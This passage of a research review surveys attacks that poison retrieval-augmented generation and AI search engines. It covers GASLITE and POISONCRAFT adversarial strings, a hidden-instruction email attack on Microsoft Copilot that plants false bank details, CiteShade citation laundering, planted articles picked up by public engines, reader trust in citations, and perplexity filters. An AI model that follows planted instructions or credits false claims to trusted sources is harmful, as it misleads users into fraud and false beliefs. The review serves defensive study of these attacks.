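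Small chunks made CRCP less successful but did not stop it. With 128-character chunks, it succeeded on 80–86% of questions when the system split documents before embedding them. It succeeded on 70–77% when the system embedded the whole document before splitting it, so that each chunk's embedding reflected the surrounding text. With 512-character chunks, it succeeded on around 90% of questions with either method.

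### GASLITE in two applications

Ben-Tov and Sharif tried their strings in two settings closer to real use. The first was a product search. They invented a phone brand and wrote a deliberately bad advertisement for it, boasting that the phone deleted its owner's most important photos. They added 200 passages promoting rival phones to MS MARCO and generated 150 questions a shopper might ask, using half to build the attack and half to test it.

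Ten copies of the advertisement alone never reached E5's top ten. With GASLITE strings attached, at least one copy made the top ten for 76% of the test questions, about as often as the iPhone at 75%. Roughly 115,000 passages contained words associated with the iPhone, compared with ten that mentioned the invented brand. The attack lowered the iPhone's rate only from 77.5% to 75% and left the Samsung Galaxy's at 82.5%. The test covered only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a language model would have recommended the invented phone.

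The second test tracked the planted text from retrieval to the final answer. The researchers used OpenWebUI, a popular open-source chat application that can answer questions from a user's own documents. They loaded it with the seven Harry Potter books and scattered ten planted passages through the first one. Each passage began with a claim that Harry is self-absorbed and doesn't deserve his fame. The researchers had made the passages for the earlier experiments, using search queries from MS MARCO, and did not adapt them to the books or to the application's chunking. They kept the application's default settings, with MiniLM as the retriever and three chunks passed to the language model, GPT-4o-mini. The set-up they describe has no reranker.

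They asked 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. For 65% of them, the three retrieved chunks included a planted passage, often joined to ordinary text from the novel because of how the application had split the book. The same claim without an optimised string was retrieved for 5%. The answer turned negative towards Harry for 35% of the questions, and for none when the books were clean or contained only the plain claim.

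The test used 20 questions, so these percentages represent 13 retrievals and seven negative answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of negative answers is about 15% to 59%. Some of the questions also favored the attacker, such as one asking whether Harry is egotistic. Even so, if all seven negative answers followed a successful retrieval, the other six retrievals did not lead to a negative answer. One answer counted as negative presented the planted claim as a view suggested by "the context provided" and added that opinions about Harry vary.

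## How does attacker text end up behind a credible citation?

A planted passage can change an answer without being cited, because the model usually predicts the citation marker like any other token.

Suppose an assistant has just written that vinegar ruins the Tervolo's heating element. The claim came from the powder company's page, which the system has labelled S3, while the manufacturer's manual is S2. The model might then give the S2 marker a probability of 0.55, the S3 marker 0.30, and no marker 0.15 (these numbers are invented). If the system always takes the most likely option, the answer cites the manual. The calculation doesn't require the marker to match the source that made the word "ruins" likely.

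*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) points out that citations added after an answer is finished can't show how the model arrived at that answer.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues distinguish between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the claim. A model that learned in training that diluted vinegar removes limescale might write this from memory, then cite a manual because it supports the claim. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. Readers couldn't distinguish such a citation from a faithful one.

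Researchers tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, using 1,444 real search questions and five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as an actor's name, and added it to the end of another document. Then they asked the question again. In one case, they added an actor's name to a document about a 1974 presidential address. Even with the name added, the document gave no information about which film role the actor played, but the model cited it alongside two genuine sources.

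When the altered document was irrelevant to the question, the model cited it for the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These figures exclude the 30–37% of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase.

The researchers also checked whether the altered documents could have produced the answer on their own. When the model had only one of the documents it had wrongly cited, it produced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the sources it originally cited.

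The experiment by Wallat and colleagues is better evidence that a matching phrase can attract a citation than of how often models answer from memory. Their summary that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is too strong, because 57% is the rate for one kind of altered document, not for the model's ordinary citations. The model may also have used the right source and then added the altered document as an extra citation.

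Authorship labels can also affect which documents a model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral on search results in which only one document contained the answer. The researchers labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, then swapped the labels. In one test, humans had written all the documents and only the labels changed. Llama 3 cited the right document for 77.6% of questions when that document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, and for 69.6% when the labels were swapped. For GPT-4, the figures were 74.0% and 70.6%.

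Across all of Abolghasemi and colleagues' tests, citation quality was 3 to 18 percentage points higher when the right document had the human label. The labels had no consistent effect on whether the answer was correct, which fits the idea that models decide what to claim and what to cite somewhat separately. Attackers can put any author line on their own pages. The researchers mention this risk but didn't test an attack, and the effect may differ in newer models.

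### When the answer points to the attacker's own site

In *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants the answer to stay correct and to recommend a fraudulent website. For example, a kettle owner would get sound advice on descaling, followed by a link to a fake Tervolo shop. Anyone who checked the advice would find it correct, which might make the link seem more trustworthy.

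Each planted text has three parts. The first is an instruction to the model to recommend the site, which makes the text an indirect prompt injection. The second is the ten most frequent words in a sample of questions, including "who" and "when". These words match many questions slightly, whereas a rare-token anchor matches a few questions strongly. The third is an adversarial string that Shao and colleagues generated with the optimiser GCG, targeting a small batch of sample questions on one of 14 topics.

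The attacker needs a copy of the retriever but doesn't need to see inside the language model or know what users will ask. The sample questions did come from the same test sets as the questions used to measure success, though, so they were a very good guide to them. With five retrieved texts per question, the results were:

| Collection and retriever | Planted text in top five | GPT-4o-mini recommended the site | DeepSeek-R1 recommended the site |
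|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| HotpotQA, SimCSE | 70.6% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 37.7% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| Natural Questions, SimCSE | 17.2% | 15.2% | 16.2% |

Retrieval was the main obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the site nearly every time it received a planted text. In the Natural Questions test with Contriever, GPT-4o-mini did so about 85% of the time when given five texts and 55% when given 20. Shao and colleagues think the extra genuine text drew the model's attention away from the planted instruction.

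Retrieval depended almost entirely on the adversarial string. In the same test, removing the frequent words lowered the rate of reaching the top five from 37.7% to 34.3%, and removing the string lowered it to zero.

These rates depend on planting a very large number of texts. The researchers call the 0.5% poisoning rate minimal, but it amounts to about 13,400 texts in Natural Questions and 26,000 in HotpotQA. By comparison, GASLITE used ten passages for a single topic. Contriever is also unusually easy to attack, and the strings worked poorly on retrievers they weren't made for. Three OpenAI embedding models placed a planted text in their top 50 for only 3–6% of questions.

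Reranking helped less here than in the pipeline tests by Nie and colleagues. When a reranker kept the best three of the five retrieved texts, GPT-4o-mini's recommendation rate on Natural Questions with Contriever fell from 31.9% to 25.1%. The collection held so many planted texts that several may have been among the five, leaving the reranker few genuine ones to choose from.

The attack also succeeds if the web address appears in the response, which is easier than getting it cited for a specific claim. In the worked example, the address follows the answer as further reading. The success rates don't measure whether the answers remained correct. The data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues is better evidence for actual citations of planted pages.

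### False references in Microsoft Copilot

An attacker may also be able to change which references the user sees. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, demonstrated this on Microsoft's Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's 365 office software, answers questions from a user's emails, chats and files.

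*Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require access to anyone's account. The attacker sends an employee an email that lists the attacker's bank details as those of a company the employer pays. If the employee later asks Copilot for that company's bank details, Copilot can find the email and present the false details as trusted information.

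The attack worked because Copilot added incoming emails to the collection it searched (Torkura, 2025, *AI Red Teaming*). Anyone who knew an employee's email address could therefore plant a document. According to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, the email contained hidden instructions to replace one set of bank details with another, and the employee didn't have to open it. OODA Loop's *Microsoft's AI Can Be Turned Into an Automated Phishing Machine* (2024) adds that Bargury got Copilot to give false references to files. Such a reference could make details from a stranger's email appear to come from the company's own records.

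Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, welcomed the findings and said the company was working with Bargury to address them. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* quotes him comparing the risks of "post-compromise abuse of AI" with those of other techniques that attackers use after breaking in. Several of Bargury's demonstrations involved post-compromise abuse, but the one with the bank details did not, because it began with an ordinary email from outside.

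MITRE later added the attack to its ATLAS catalogue as a case study, according to Zenity Labs. The attack remains a proof of concept from 2024. Bargury showed that it could work but did not show how often it would, and Lazzaro cautioned that the demonstrations were not evidence of widespread use by hackers.

### Crediting a trusted source with the false claim

CiteShade, an attack Guo presented in September 2026, is designed for citation laundering, such as crediting the powder company's claim about vinegar to the manufacturer's manual.

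Guo tested six open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. The test set had 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from MultiModalQA, whose questions often require combining text with tables. Each question came with three sources. Two contained genuine evidence, and the attacker replaced the third. The attacker wanted the model to cite one of the genuine sources, called the laundering target.

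Of the three conditions for a full attack (retrieval, generation and citation), this set-up guarantees the first by always including the planted source in the prompt. Guo then measured three rates:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of answers that contain the false answer.
- **Target citation rate:** the share that cite the laundering target.
- **Citation laundering rate:** the share that do both.

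A stricter version of the laundering rate also requires the planted source to be the main cause of the answer. The full definition is:

$$L=[\hat{y}=y^*]\wedge[b\in C(A)]\wedge[\text{support}(S_b,y^*)=0]\wedge[\Delta_a>\Delta_i\ \text{for all}\ i\neq a]$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The model's answer $\hat{y}$ must match the false answer $y^*$, and the target's index $b$ must be among the citations $C(A)$. The target $S_b$ must contain no support for the false answer. In the last bracket, $\Delta_i$ measures the influence of source $i$, and $a$ is the planted source. Guo calculates influence by deleting a source and running the model again:

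$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid Q,S)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid Q,S\setminus\{S_i\})\right)$$

The first $p$ is the model's probabilities for the answer, given the question $Q$ and all the sources $S$. The second is the same but without source $i$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the two differ. The calculation ignores the citation markers.

Suppose that with all three sources, the model gives "vinegar ruins it" a probability of 0.80 and "vinegar is fine" 0.20. Without the powder company's page, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90, so the page's influence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Without the manual, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, so the manual's influence is about 0.01. If the answer cites the manual, it meets the stricter definition.

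#### Results on one model

Guo used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the reference model. These are its results on MultiModalQA:

| Planted source | False answer | Cites the target | Laundering | Laundering, planted source is main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 0% | – |
| One false sentence | 48% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| Explicit instruction | 29% | 35% | 13% | 8% |
| False article with attribution | 68% | 25% | 13% | 5% |

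The main form of CiteShade is a false article that another language model writes in the style of an encyclopedia. The article contains no instructions and ends by crediting the false answer to the trusted source.

Getting the model to repeat a false claim was much easier than getting it to cite the wrong source. Without the sentence of attribution, the model still gave the false answer in 55% of cases, but laundering occurred in only 1%. Guo describes a conflict between the two aims, because text that argues convincingly for the false answer does nothing to steer the citation towards someone else's document.

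Even the 13% may overstate the attacker's control. The reference model cited the target in 25% of answers both with no attack and with the false article. If false answers (68%) and citations of the target (25%) were unrelated, 17% of answers would contain both. On this model, the attack seems mostly to have changed the claim, not how often the target was cited. The article raised the target's citation rate in only three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

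The planted source had the most influence in five of the 13 laundered answers. In seven others, the trusted source the model cited had the most influence, and Guo's definition treats those citations as honest. But a reader who opened the cited source still wouldn't find the claim there. For readers, 13% is therefore the more relevant figure, while 5% is how often laundering happened in the way Guo's theory describes.

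Guo also reports that the planted source drove the answer in every measured case. This result comes from a different test, on 20 false answers from each of five simpler attacks. That test measured how much less likely the false answer became when each source was removed, whereas the stricter laundering rate counts any change in the answer's probabilities.

#### Differences between models

Guo checked the articles against the reference model and then reused them on the other five, again with MultiModalQA:

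| Model | Cites the target with no attack | False answer (article) | Laundering (article) | Laundering (explicit instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |

The highest laundering rate, 84%, came from instructing Gemma to give the false answer and cite the target. Gemma sometimes copied the instruction into its answer, which would alert most readers. Without an instruction, its rate was 64%.

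Guo concludes that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this, since it hardly ever cites in the expected format and so can't launder. The other five models show no clear pattern. Qwen3-8B cites the target often and had a laundering rate of 9% with the article, while Gemma cites it less often and had the highest rate.

On HotpotQA, the five models that cite sources had laundering rates of 19–49% when the article was planted. Not all of this can be due to the article, because 3–13% of their answers counted as laundering without an attack.

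#### Position, labels and prompts

With no attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Moving the target from first to second place, and the planted source to third, raised laundering from 3% to 13% when the attack was an explicit instruction and from 2% to 6% when it was one false sentence. False answers also became more common, from 27% to 48% for the single sentence, so the model's tendency to cite the second source explains only part of the increase in laundering.

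The model also followed labels independently of the text they were attached to. After Guo swapped the labels, the model cited S1, now attached to the attacker's text, in 20% of answers and the text originally labeled S1 in 10%.

Asking for more citations made the attack succeed more often. When the prompt requested a citation after every claim, laundering rose from 13% to 29% for the explicit instruction and from 6% to 10% for one false sentence. Each additional citation gives the model another chance to cite the target.

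#### How far the results apply

Each percentage in these tables comes from 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 21% for the 13% laundering rate and 2% to 11% for the 5% rate. Guo counted a false answer whenever its text appeared in the response, so a response that denied the false answer could be miscounted. Guo found no such errors in 22 laundered answers checked by hand.

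The models are small, and the reference model answered only 46% of the MultiModalQA questions correctly even without an attack. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models would be better at detecting disagreement between sources, or would cite more often and give the attacker more opportunities. Commercial systems often pass more than three sources to the model, so the position effects could be quite different.

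The fixed order also helps the attacker. Guo's attacker isn't supposed to control the other sources or the order of the results, but the main tests put the target in the position the model tends to cite. The attribution sentence also refers to the target by its label. A real system may assign labels only after retrieval, so an attacker would have to guess that the manual will be S2.

### Has anyone tested retrieval and laundering together?

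None of the studies described here tests rare-word or optimised retrieval together with citation laundering. Guo separately added the false articles to a collection of about 500 documents to check whether a retriever would find them. A dense retriever ranked them in the top five for 97% of questions and first for 44%. The articles contained no adversarial string, and a planted page in a collection of millions would have to outrank far more documents.

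*The RAG Paradox* (2025) comes closer to combining retrieval with a credible source, in an attack on systems that disclose their sources. The attacker works out which parts of a question the retrieved documents reflect, writes false text to match, and plants it in one of the disclosed sources. An answer could then cite a site that the reader recognises. This isn't laundering, because the cited source does contain the false claim.

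Guo's 97% retrieval rate and the 13% laundering rate can't simply be multiplied to conclude that the full attack works about 13% of the time, because the planted source ranked differently in the two tests. The laundering test always put it third, while the retriever often ranked it first. Moving it to first would change its label and position, which both affect the citations. An adversarial string might also make the planted page less convincing to the language model.

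Rare words also make laundering harder, because the attacker's text must be credited to a genuine source and a completely empty data void has none. A product name such as "Tervolo" may work better, since a search for it would probably also return the manufacturer's manual.

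## How exposed are public AI search engines, and do readers notice false citations?

Outsiders can see which sources a public AI search engine cites, but not how it ranks them. They can also publish something on one of the cited sites and check whether it appears in later answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues did both in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which covered ten engines: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, and six from China (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao).

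### Which sites do the engines cite, and who can post there?

In March 2026, the researchers put 120 questions to each engine, about half in Chinese and half in English. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. Wenxin, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, drew 70.8% of its citations from just 20 domains, while DeepSeek drew 20.5% from its top 20. Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations. ChatGPT's most-cited domain, Wikipedia, supplied 3.2% of ChatGPT's.

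An attacker would need a different plan for each engine. On average, two engines share only about seven of their 20 most-cited domains, and fewer if one engine is Chinese and the other isn't.

Concentration helps an attacker only if strangers can publish on the popular domains. On average, 8.2 of an engine's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users. This figure overstates the exposure somewhat because it counts whole domains. For example, a citation to YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's official channel, where nobody else can upload a video.

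Liu and colleagues then tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and post harmless test content. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or without visible review. GitHub, LinkedIn and Medium required only an email address. Reddit, which had 572 citations in the first part of the study, was harder to use because it restricts accounts without a good record and often deletes newcomers' posts. Yahoo accepted articles only from media partners.

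### What happened to the planted articles?

In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles about three topics across nine platforms that the engines often cited. Each article contained invented phrases or figures, called markers, that appeared nowhere else. A marker in an answer showed that the engine had used the article, even if it didn't cite it. For a week, they asked every engine five questions a day about each topic.

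Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The topic made a large difference:

| Topic | Engines that cited an article | All answers: cited an article | After first citation: cited an article | After first citation: repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 40% | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36.4% | 4.7% |
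| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns leave out engines that never cited the articles and the days before each remaining engine's first citation, so they show how persistent a citation was once it appeared. The "all answers" column is a better guide to an attacker's chances, but its figures are approximate because the study doesn't give the exact number of answers for each topic.

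The invented concept was a data void, so the engines had nothing else to cite. The invented product had no genuine pages either, yet it did much worse, possibly because the researchers asked shopping questions, which an engine can answer by recommending real products. The opinion topic already had plenty of coverage and is the closest of the three to an ordinary contested question, but it is only one topic.

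In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues published three posts on each of ten more invented topics. The results were similar to those for the first invented concept. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post.

Doubao cited the invented concept the day after the articles were published, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the concept when the test ended four days later. A publishing platform that takes down a false page therefore can't assume that the claim has disappeared from AI search answers.

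The platform an article appeared on mattered more than the number of articles posted. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places, and put one of each pair on a platform that the engines often cited and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always showed up first. On the other platforms, it took at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week. In the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the choice of host also mattered most.

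### How much does the $14 purchase show?

Companies now sell this kind of publicity as "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), which means getting a client mentioned or cited in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote a research technique they had invented. The vendor confirmed payment at 18:16 and had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms by 18:44. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented terms, which hadn't appeared in any answer before the purchase.

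The markers make it almost certain that the vendor's post caused the answer. But one success is weak evidence of how often such purchases work, since it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The post also had no competition, because no genuine page discussed the technique. A post promoting a real descaling powder would have to compete with the manufacturer's manual and every other guide to kettles.

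The vendor posted from accounts that had published on unrelated commercial subjects. An attacker who hires such a service therefore doesn't need to open new accounts, which publishing platforms may treat with more suspicion.

### Displayed sources as a guide for attackers

*The RAG Paradox* is named for a dilemma that affects all these engines. Showing sources lets readers check an answer, but it also shows attackers which sites to publish on and what kind of text the engine retrieves. Hiding the sources would deny attackers this information but also stop readers from checking.

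The experiments with popular and unpopular platforms suggest that this information is valuable, but it is incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what an engine retrieved, because engines may visit pages without citing them. This limits outside researchers as much as it limits attackers.

*The RAG Paradox* tested the idea on live systems by publishing a fake profile of an invented person, Vyrelin Drosamir, on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Perplexity both used it in their answers. The study then planted false text about other subjects, using only questions that both engines had previously answered correctly. Perplexity listed a planted page among its sources for 70% of questions about product reviews and 50% of everyday questions, compared with 10% of each for ChatGPT. For questions about invented people,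 the rates were 100% for Perplexity and 75% for ChatGPT.

One planted text falsely claimed that the US tax authority had changed its rules in 2024 and that people could no longer pay for the Oura Ring, a fitness tracker, from tax-free health accounts. Perplexity had originally answered that they could, but it reversed its answer after the researchers published the text. The tests used only ten everyday questions and ten about products, so the percentages are rough. Still, the Oura Ring case shows that a planted page can change an answer about a real product, even when genuine pages also cover it.

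These were deliberate tests. The best evidence here of activity outside research is the Kremlin-linked Pravda network, which Alyukov and colleagues found among chatbots' sources. As a commercial example, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Allsopp on brands that promote AI-generated "best" lists with themselves in first place.

None of these public cases is known to have involved an optimised string. The researchers and the GEO vendor used readable prose, and the Copilot demonstration, which targeted a private assistant, used hidden instructions. Researchers have tried optimised strings on known retrievers, a chat application and a commercial embedding model, but none of these is a public search engine with an unknown ranking method. An attacker who can get cited by writing a normal article on a popular site has little reason to add gibberish that might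 expose the attack.

### Political answers in Japan and the United States

Mochizuki and colleagues measured what share of AI search engines' citations come from sites that are easy to publish on. In September 2025, they asked versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with web search 180 questions about the policies and ideology of Japanese political parties and 100 about those of American parties. They asked each question five times, for 4,200 answers in total.

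For the Japanese questions, 61–63% of citations led to the relevant party's official site. For the American questions, the share was 44% for GPT-5, 28% for Claude and 27% for Gemini. The researchers conclude that American political answers are more exposed to planted text because more of their citations lead to other sites. But some of those citations may still be hard to fake, such as the 24% of GPT-5's citations in the American answers that went to academic or government sites.

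In the American test, easily edited sources, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations but at most 8% of GPT-5's, since GPT-5's other categories add up to 92%. The figure of about 30% in the paper's summary therefore doesn't hold for all three models.

To classify a source, the researchers first checked its address against a list of official party sites. If it wasn't listed, two AI models with web search used the address and the domain's registration record to judge what kind of organisation published the page. The researchers settled disagreements by hand, but nobody would have caught a mistake that both models made. They then gave each type of publisher a low, medium or high barrier. Because every page from one type of publisher gets the same barrier, a preprint that anyone can upload counts the same as a peer-reviewed paper. A party's official X account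 could also count as easily edited, even though only the party can post there.

Mochizuki and colleagues also found that the engines often cited easily edited sources without reflecting them closely in the answer. They used embeddings to compare every sentence in an answer with every sentence on the cited page, and kept the highest similarity. Official and academic sources were more common among close matches (0.9 or above), and easily edited ones among weak matches (below 0.8). In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the invented product was likewise cited more often than it was used, with citations in 36.4% of answers and markers in only 4.7%.

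But sentence similarity is a crude measure of influence. An engine might thoroughly reword a claim from a forum post, which would lower the score. A sentence saying that vinegar damages a kettle could score highly against one saying that it doesn't. An attacker who only wants the answer to link to a fraudulent shop doesn't need it to repeat anything from the page.

### How many cited pages did AI write?

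Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

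Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers assembled. In a harder test, they gave it 105 articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. Pangram missed 31.4% of them, assuming that AI wrote them all. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and never wrongly flagged human writing, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated.

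The assumption about human writing is open to doubt. The 200 human texts all predated 2022 and came from only four kinds of source: research abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Many people now use AI to correct their grammar or polish a draft, and it is hard to say whether their pages should count as human or AI writing. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so they couldn't confirm the labels that way.

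An AI-generated page also isn't necessarily false or planted. The audit shows that these engines don't reliably keep out machine-written text, which an attacker can easily produce in bulk, but it doesn't show how much of that text was meant to deceive. A more relevant figure for accuracy comes from an audit described in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), in which about 11% of 98,020 claims in AI answers were judged to have insufficient support.

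### Do references make a page more persuasive to a model?

If models prefer text that looks scholarly, an attacker could add references to a false page so that models are more likely to use it. Some evidence supports this. According to Mochizuki and colleagues, earlier research on GEO found that adding web addresses to a page can make engines cite it more. In experiments by Abolghasemi and colleagues, labelling a text as human-written also attracted citations. Some of the false text that fooled Perplexity in *The RAG Paradox* claimed support from recent studies and academic institutions, but it also directly contradicted the correct answer, which may have mattered more.

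The matched articles by Liu and colleagues, however, show that signs of authority don't make up for a site that the engine seldom cites. All the articles followed a template with at least three of these signs, such as statistics, attributed quotations or outside references. The engines still ignored the articles on unpopular platforms until there were 20 or more, if they cited them at all.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of scholarly references, since a web address may not point to research and a human author may not be an expert. Liu and colleagues never published a version without the signs of authority, so they can't tell whether those signs helped on the popular platforms. A direct test would show a model two pages that differ only in their references and record which claim it repeats and which page it cites.

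### Do citations raise readers' trust?

Citations make people trust AI answers more, even when the citations are bad. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. People who saw references with the answers trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them, than people who saw no references. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken, irrelevant or invented.

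The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. References significantly increased trust for three of the nine questions (inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI) but not for the other six, which included vaccines, immigration and gun control.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a slightly more encouraging result. They let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones.

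The two experiments gave different results on whether people respond to the quality of a citation, possibly because the bad citations were of different types. A random link in the second experiment could lead to a page on a different subject, which is obvious from the address, whereas an invented reference can look plausible. Citation laundering should be even harder to notice, because the cited source is real and relevant, but neither experiment tested it.

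Random citations did not measurably increase trust once participants had looked at them. When participants hovered over a random citation to see its address, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. These participants may have been suspicious to begin with, since nobody told them to check.

Citations could matter for questions like the kettle one. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources increased trust more than the other explanations they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources on questions of opinion.

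### How often do people open the sources?

Few people click the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and only about 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source cited in the overview. At that rate, if an AI Overview credited the Tervolo manual with a false warning about vinegar, about ten in every 1,000 visits would lead to a click on a cited source, and not necessarily on the manual.

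The true rate could be a little higher because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, after the searches had taken place, so some people may have seen different ones. People clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits with an overview, compared with 15% of visits without one, so overviews may make them less likely to see a page that contradicts the answer.

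People check citations more often in experiments, where they know they are being studied. In the test by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of participants did so at least once. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any of the nine. They rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

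People may doubt an answer even if they don't click its citations. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants mostly didn't open the chatbot's links, but 82 of them consulted outside sources for all six questions, while 63 never did. Searching elsewhere could be a better check than clicking when the citation leads to an attacker's own page.

People experienced with references may not check them either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 academic peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected that a submitted paper contained a fake one. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing the relevant excerpt from a source next to the answer, which would let a kettle owner see what the manual says about vinegar without opening it.

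## Can planted text be detected before the model reads it?

A defender can check documents when they enter the collection, or check only those a search returns, before they reach the prompt. Nearly all the published checks detect a side effect of the attacker's effort to rank highly, such as garbled wording or an unusually long embedding. None of them tests whether a passage is true. If the powder company's page ranks highly only because it is a clear page about the Tervolo, there may be no side effect to find.

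### Garbled wording

The simplest check is a perplexity filter, which removes any passage whose text a language model predicts too poorly. Perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so an operator can calculate it once, when the system indexes the passage.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested a perplexity limit of 200, measured with the small language model GPT-2. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) and three attacks. PoisonedRAG and Phantom used HotFlip strings, which are usually gibberish. AdvDecoding has a language model propose the words, so its text reads more naturally. The table shows the share of retrieved planted documents that each filter removed, with ranges covering the three datasets. It includes norm filters and GMTP, which are described next.

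| Attack | Retriever | Perplexity filter | Norm filter | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | DPR | 99.6–100% | 0–2% | 99.9–100% |
| PoisonedRAG | Contriever | 99.8–100% | 100% | 98.7–99.4% |
| Phantom | DPR | 100% | 0–13% | 100% |
| Phantom | Contriever | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding | DPR | 21–62% | 0% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding | Contriever | 2–87% | 95–100% | 97–100% |

The perplexity filter caught almost all the planted text made with HotFlip but was unreliable against AdvDecoding. When there was no attack, it changed ranking quality by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

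Fluent planted text can have lower perplexity than genuine text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) reports a perplexity of 143 for genuine documents. On Natural Questions, documents with HotFlip strings made for Contriever scored 989, documents with the question copied into them scored 119, and documents from AdvRAGgen, the researchers' own fluent attack, scored 74. A perplexity filter strict enough to remove the AdvRAGgen documents would probably remove most of the genuine ones too. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that fluent variants of GASLITE kept most of their success after perplexity filtering.

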